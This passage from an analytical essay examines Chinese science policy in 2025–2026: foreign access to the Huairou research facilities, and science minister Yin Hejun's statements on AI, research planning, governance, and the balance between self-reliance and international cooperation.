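The usual Chinese answer is that other countries put up the barriers. In *What Can We Read in the Beijing Science Declaration?* (2026), a commentary for the state news site Guangming Online, Zhan Zhao blames "certain countries" for politicising technology and splitting the world's research networks, and cites China's shared facilities and the Zhongguancun Forum as proof of its openness. Zhan is right that foreign restrictions have made joint work harder. But the commentary does not address China's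 limits on data exports, and a country can keep its databases closed even if it shares facilities such as telescopes.

The science ministry's own newspaper published a more useful criticism, Lu Chengkuan's *The Key to Big Science Facilities Is to "Use Them Well"* (2026). Lu praises FAST but complains that some other facilities sit underused for long periods after a grand launch. Some lack the research teams and technical staff to turn good equipment into results. Evaluators also look mainly at papers and prizes, so a facility gains little by helping outsiders. Lu wants evaluators to count open hours and outside users too, and funding to depend on the results. The Chinese government could fix this problem alone, since it doesn't involve Washington.

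Beijing began to respond in July 2026, when it issued twelve measures for Huairou's facilities, including better arrangements for opening them to users, according to Wang Haonan's report on the measures (2026). The measures also support organised research campaigns and a list of projects on "key core technologies", the standard phrase for technologies China does not want to buy from abroad. Those projects will need time on the same machines as foreign visitors, and the report does not indicate who would get priority.

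### Access by late 2026

Six months after the forum, officials were still promising to turn the plan into projects. When the four parties met in Shanghai on 11 September, vice-minister Zhang Guangjun said China wanted to move from consensus to concrete projects, according to Liu. Andrea Brito Latgé, Brazil's vice-minister for science, also asked for action and for cooperation that benefits both sides. The meeting closed with an announcement that South Africa would host the next one.

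Foreign scientists who came to Beijing in October for a meeting of the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, were complimentary. Brian Schmidt, an Australian astronomer and Nobel laureate, hoped to keep working with Chinese colleagues on the new facilities, according to the China Association for Science and Technology. Dai Xiaopei's *China, a New Coordinate for Global Scientific Cooperation* (2026) reports that Robbert Dijkgraaf, the council's new president, toured Huairou and said its powerful new X-ray source could serve researchers from around the world.

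These are hopes and first impressions. The figures for SECUF and the rest of Huairou date from March and April 2026, too early to reflect the announcement. Even before it, foreign scientists had real access to some of China's best equipment, though at SECUF they used only a small share of the time. It won't be clear whether that share has grown since March until the facilities publish a full year's figures for foreign users.

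## What Yin has said about AI and cooperation at other venues

Yin has said far more about AI elsewhere than official reports record him saying at the Zhongguancun Forum. Between April 2024 and July 2026, he gave interviews to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and wrote articles for it and for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. He also took questions at press conferences in Beijing and spoke at meetings in Shanghai and South Africa.

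Yin has to follow party policy even in a signed article, and his staff probably draft much of it. Some passages are clearly stock text. Yin's *Qiushi* article of June 2026 and a talk that the *People's Daily* published a month later describe AI's effect on research in almost identical words. His emphasis and the changes from one year to the next therefore matter more than any single sentence.

### From new technology to state-directed research

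Yin set out his basic argument in *Strengthen Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2024), an interview with the *People's Daily* that April. He starts from the Marxist idea that production needs workers, tools and things to work on, such as raw materials. He argues that new technology produces new quality productive forces by improving all three.

Workers need more specialised knowledge to run advanced equipment, but Yin says unmanned factories and automated ports free them from harsh natural conditions and give them a better place to work. New materials and processes lead to better tools, and digital technology connects producers through networks and platforms. New technology also widens the range of things people can work on, and Yin includes AI in this category, along with quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and big data. He does not explain why he puts AI here and not among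 the tools, as most people would, but he may have been thinking of the data and digital products that people now work on.

The part about workers is the weakest. An unmanned factory frees its workers from unpleasant conditions, but it may also leave them without wages. Yin does not mention job losses in the interview or say who would pay for retraining.

In *Deepen Reform of the Science and Technology System*, a signed article in the *People's Daily* in August 2024, Yin wrote that disciplines were merging and that "data-driven" work had become an important way to innovate. He named AI as one of several technologies making rapid progress, but did not yet say it was changing how scientists work.

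By June 2026, Yin had written in *Qiushi* that AI was "driving a paradigm shift in research methods" and could make research more efficient and speed up discoveries. In the article, *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance* (2026), he also argued that basic research now reaches the market sooner, that the boundaries between basic research, applied research and product development are blurring, and that scientists increasingly need large instruments and big, organised teams. The passage contains no example of a discovery made with AI. The journal's website reprinted it separately a few days later as *The Root of Future Industries Lies in Science and Technology* (2026).

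Yin thinks the state should organise research around what industry will need. In the April 2024 interview, he wanted officials to forecast which technologies could create new industries, monitor the most competitive fields and set up major projects. He called for "goal-oriented basic research" and for national laboratories, universities and leading companies to fight together like a large army. He also wanted companies to lead in turning research into products.

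Yang Xiaoyu and Chen Zhen report in *First Ministers' Corridor* (2026) that Yin spoke about research and industry at the "ministers' corridor" on 5 March 2026. He said that research should aim at industry's needs and that industry should rely on research, with the government planning the two together. Yin did not mention AI in the remarks they report. He also said that China had spent more than 3.92 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, of which nearly 280 billion, or about 7 per cent, went to basic research.

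Yin explained the role of basic research in a talk on 25 June 2026, part of a lecture series that the party's propaganda department helped organise. The *People's Daily* published the talk in question-and-answer form as *Build a Strong Science and Technology Country* (2026). Yin wants scientists to work in two directions. Going "from 0 to 1" means making an original discovery with no planned use. Going "from 1 to 0" means starting with a technology that China needs but cannot make, and working back to the scientific problem that stands in the way. For example, an engineer who cannot make a certain chip may first need a physicist to explain why a material behaves as it does.

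The argument is incomplete, because if discoveries become products more quickly, a government gains more from choosing the right research but has less time to notice a wrong choice. Yin partly allows for this. In the 2024 interview he recommended pursuing several technical routes at once. In the August article he supported high-risk basic research, more freedom for scientists to choose their methods, and a way for a named expert to recommend a project that other reviewers disagree about. These precautions are sensible, but they also imply that officials can't always tell in advance which research industry will need.

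Yin writes with more urgency in *Qiushi*. He describes AI as moving from specialised towards general intelligence, with agents as "an important new direction" and embodied AI as the likely route to humanoid robots. He links past technological revolutions to the rise and fall of great powers, and writes that whoever makes original breakthroughs faster and turns them into industries will "fully command the initiative in future industries and strategic competition". Even slow progress, in his view, counts as falling behind. *Qiushi* (2026) explains in its editor's note that it ran the article to help readers study a speech by Xi Jinping on future industries, so Yin had less choice of theme than usual. But the idea of a race was not new to him, as he had already written in August 2024 that high technology was the "main battlefield" of international competition.

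### What he claims for Chinese AI

At a State Council Information Office press conference on 18 September 2025, Yin said that China had developed several world-class general-purpose AI models, some with accuracy above 95 per cent. Li Hongyang's report in *China Daily*, *High-tech drives nation's innovation capabilities* (2025), does not name the models or the test, or explain what the 95 per cent measures.

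The 95 per cent figure means very little without knowing which test it comes from. A model might get 95 per cent of answers right on a school exam and far fewer on research problems. The figure could also refer to a narrow task such as recognising speech, where 95 per cent would be ordinary. It can't support the claim that the models are world-class, because that depends on how foreign models did on the same test. The claim is still reasonable, because developers around the world use Chinese models.

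Yin also said that China had created more than 100 "exemplary application scenarios" for AI. These are probably demonstration projects that officials hold up for others to copy. The figure roughly indicates how widely the government is promoting AI, but not how many projects save money or work reliably. Yin said humanoid robots were spreading in car manufacturing, logistics and power inspection, and he predicted that they would become a trillion-yuan industry.

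Five weeks later, on 24 October 2025, Yin presented the plans for 2026 to 2030 at another press conference. The party's Central Committee had just adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan. According to Xinhua's *Chinese sci-tech minister outlines innovation plans for 2026-2030 period* (2025), he promised more basic research and a focus on "new model algorithms and high-end AI chips". He also promised to continue "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. He said China had more than 4,500 AI companies at the end of 2024. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 figure at more than 6,200.

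Chips are the more revealing part of Yin's promise. Chinese companies already publish strong models, but they need advanced chips to train better models and serve more users, and American export controls limit which ones they can buy. Better algorithms also help, because more efficient models need fewer chips. In his June 2026 talk, Yin named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as leading Chinese models and praised the open-source ecosystem around them. He listed integrated circuits first among the products whose core technologies China still had to master.

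### Safety, ethics and law

Yin has discussed AI governance only briefly and in general terms. His fullest statement came at the October 2025 press conference. Li Menghan, in *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (2025), reports that Yin wanted to refine laws, regulations, policies, "application norms" and ethical guidelines. He also wanted AI to be "an international public good that benefits humanity", and called for a global AI governance system to "collectively address global challenges". These remarks take up the last two of the article's eleven paragraphs. Yin named no risks, so the laws and guidelines could cover anything from fake videos to systems that escape their operators' control.

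Yin spoke of refining the AI rules, which can mean making them clearer or more complete without making them stricter. The trade news service MLex went further in the title of its summary, *China outlines plan to tighten AI governance, boost core technologies breakthroughs* (2025), which suggests that stricter rules were coming, as they may have been.

His *People's Daily* pieces contain even less. At the end of his last answer in the April 2024 interview, he promised to improve the laws on developing and using new technologies. He mentioned this alongside fair competition and said that both would provide "good soil" for new quality productive forces. He presented law as a way to help companies grow and did not say whether it would also protect people from harm.

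In the long August 2024 article, Yin gave research ethics one clause, between a reform of how institutions evaluate research and a crackdown on academic misconduct. He did not mention AI there, and the context suggests that he meant researchers' behaviour. Elsewhere in the article he called for a system to monitor, warn of and respond to "science and technology security risks". He most likely meant the risk that foreign suppliers would cut China off, not AI safety, because in the same sentence he asked for a more independent supply of the basic equipment and materials that research depends on.

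The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which adds to the confusion. Yin gave *anquan* a whole paragraph in *Strengthen the Fundamental Support of Scientific and Technological Innovation*, his November 2024 article in the *People's Daily*. The threat he describes is foreign governments holding back China's high-tech industry. His remedy is more Chinese technology, which is roughly the opposite of what someone worried that AI developers are moving too fast would want.

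In the June 2026 talk, Yin quoted Xi as saying that the new technological revolution was among the uncertainties "hardest to control". In the rest of the quotation, Xi says that the revolution is an opportunity for those who seize it and a challenge for those who don't, so the warning is about missing out rather than about the technology itself. Yin mentions AI governance only once in the published talk, at the end, where he says that China should take an active part in making international rules for AI, biotechnology and space.

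Other senior officials have been more specific. In *Planning Ahead for and Developing Future Industries* (2026), the speech that *Qiushi* published alongside Yin's article, Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with technology going out of control, ethical failures and the misuse of data. He was speaking about future industries in general, which include embodied AI, fusion power and quantum technology. Li Lecheng was speaking only about AI when he told reporters in March 2026 that it must remain under human control. Yin spoke at the same event about research and industry.

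Yin's job may explain part of the difference, since questions about AI rules now tend to go to Li's ministry. Even when the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and business leaders in Beijing, held a seminar on AI development and governance in March 2024, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui spoke for Yin's ministry, according to the China Development Research Foundation (2024). Yin's brevity is therefore weak evidence that he thinks the risks are small. But he did not say in these articles, interviews and press conferences how much of the AI budget should go to making systems safer, though his ministry plans and funds research.

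### Openness and self-reliance

Yin made his strongest appeals for cooperation within a few days of each other in September 2025. On the 20th he opened the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai, which his ministry runs with the city government. China Daily's *Global scientists gather at 2025 Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai* (2025) quotes him as promising more scientific exchanges between governments and between private groups. He also promised faster progress on large international research projects and closer work with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment and construction.

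He then led a delegation to the G20 research ministers' meeting in South Africa, held from 22 to 25 September. An unsigned report, *Chinese Minister of Science and Technology Yin Hejun led a delegation* (2025), summarises his speech there. Yin argued that open and inclusive cooperation helps sustainable development and narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. To show China's commitment, he cited its initiatives on cooperation and open science, its sharing of research facilities, and its part in the global governance of AI and research ethics. He signed an agreement with South Africa on large international research projects. He also courted developed countries, meeting ministers or senior officials from Canada, Germany, Norway and Switzerland.

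Ten months earlier, in the November 2024 article, he had argued for self-reliance. He accused "some countries" of building "small yards with high fences" and forcing the world's supply chains apart to hold back China's high-tech industry. "Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a limited set of sensitive technologies. Yin concluded that China must keep the "lifeline" of science and technology in its own hands. He called for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, advanced materials, basic software and seeds, and for the government to buy more Chinese innovations.

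Yin also calls for openness when addressing a domestic audience. In the closing section of the November article, he repeats the promise of a global research fund and says he wants to let more foreign scientists into China's national research programmes. In the August article, he proposed opening major facilities to scientists worldwide and exploring an immigration system for skilled technical workers. His emphasis does shift with the audience, as the reports from Shanghai and South Africa contain nothing about fences or lifelines.

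The two aims fit together reasonably well if they apply to different things, since China can build its own chips and still share a telescope. Most items on Yin's self-reliance list are products that a foreign government can stop selling. For joint research, his June 2026 talk named climate change, food security and energy security, problems whose solutions would benefit every country. Liu Hongkui (2026), an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further in *Promote Scientific and Technological Innovation* and argues that each aim supports the other. Liu reasons that strong domestic technology lets a country negotiate as an equal, while working with others helps it learn faster and makes it more likely to stay ahead. Many of Yin's proposals fit this argument, since research funds, jobs and visas for foreign scientists all bring knowledge into China.

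Foreign partners may find that less reassuring than Liu intends. If cooperation is partly a way to become self-reliant, they will wonder how much cooperation China will want once it is self-reliant. Yin could answer that foreign restrictions made self-reliance necessary. That answer has considerable merit, but lifting the restrictions would probably not change his mind, because a later government could bring them back. In April 2024 he described the problem as other countries' control of supply chains, which would remain even if those countries were friendly.

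The aims conflict most clearly over AI, which Yin puts on both lists. In November 2024 he named it first among the fields where national projects should achieve breakthroughs. In October 2025 he called for AI to become a public good, and in June 2026 he wrote about who would command future industries. Sharing AI with everyone requires publishing work that helps rivals, which a country that wants to command the field has a reason to avoid.

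Open-source models have let China avoid much of this choice so far. When DeepSeek publishes a model, foreigners get a useful tool and the company gains users and influence. But publishing is easiest for a company that is trying to catch up, because its rivals have little to learn from it. The choice would be harder if a Chinese model were clearly the best in the world or had obvious military uses. Yin has praised open-source AI and called for China to win the race, but he has not said what should happen to such a model.
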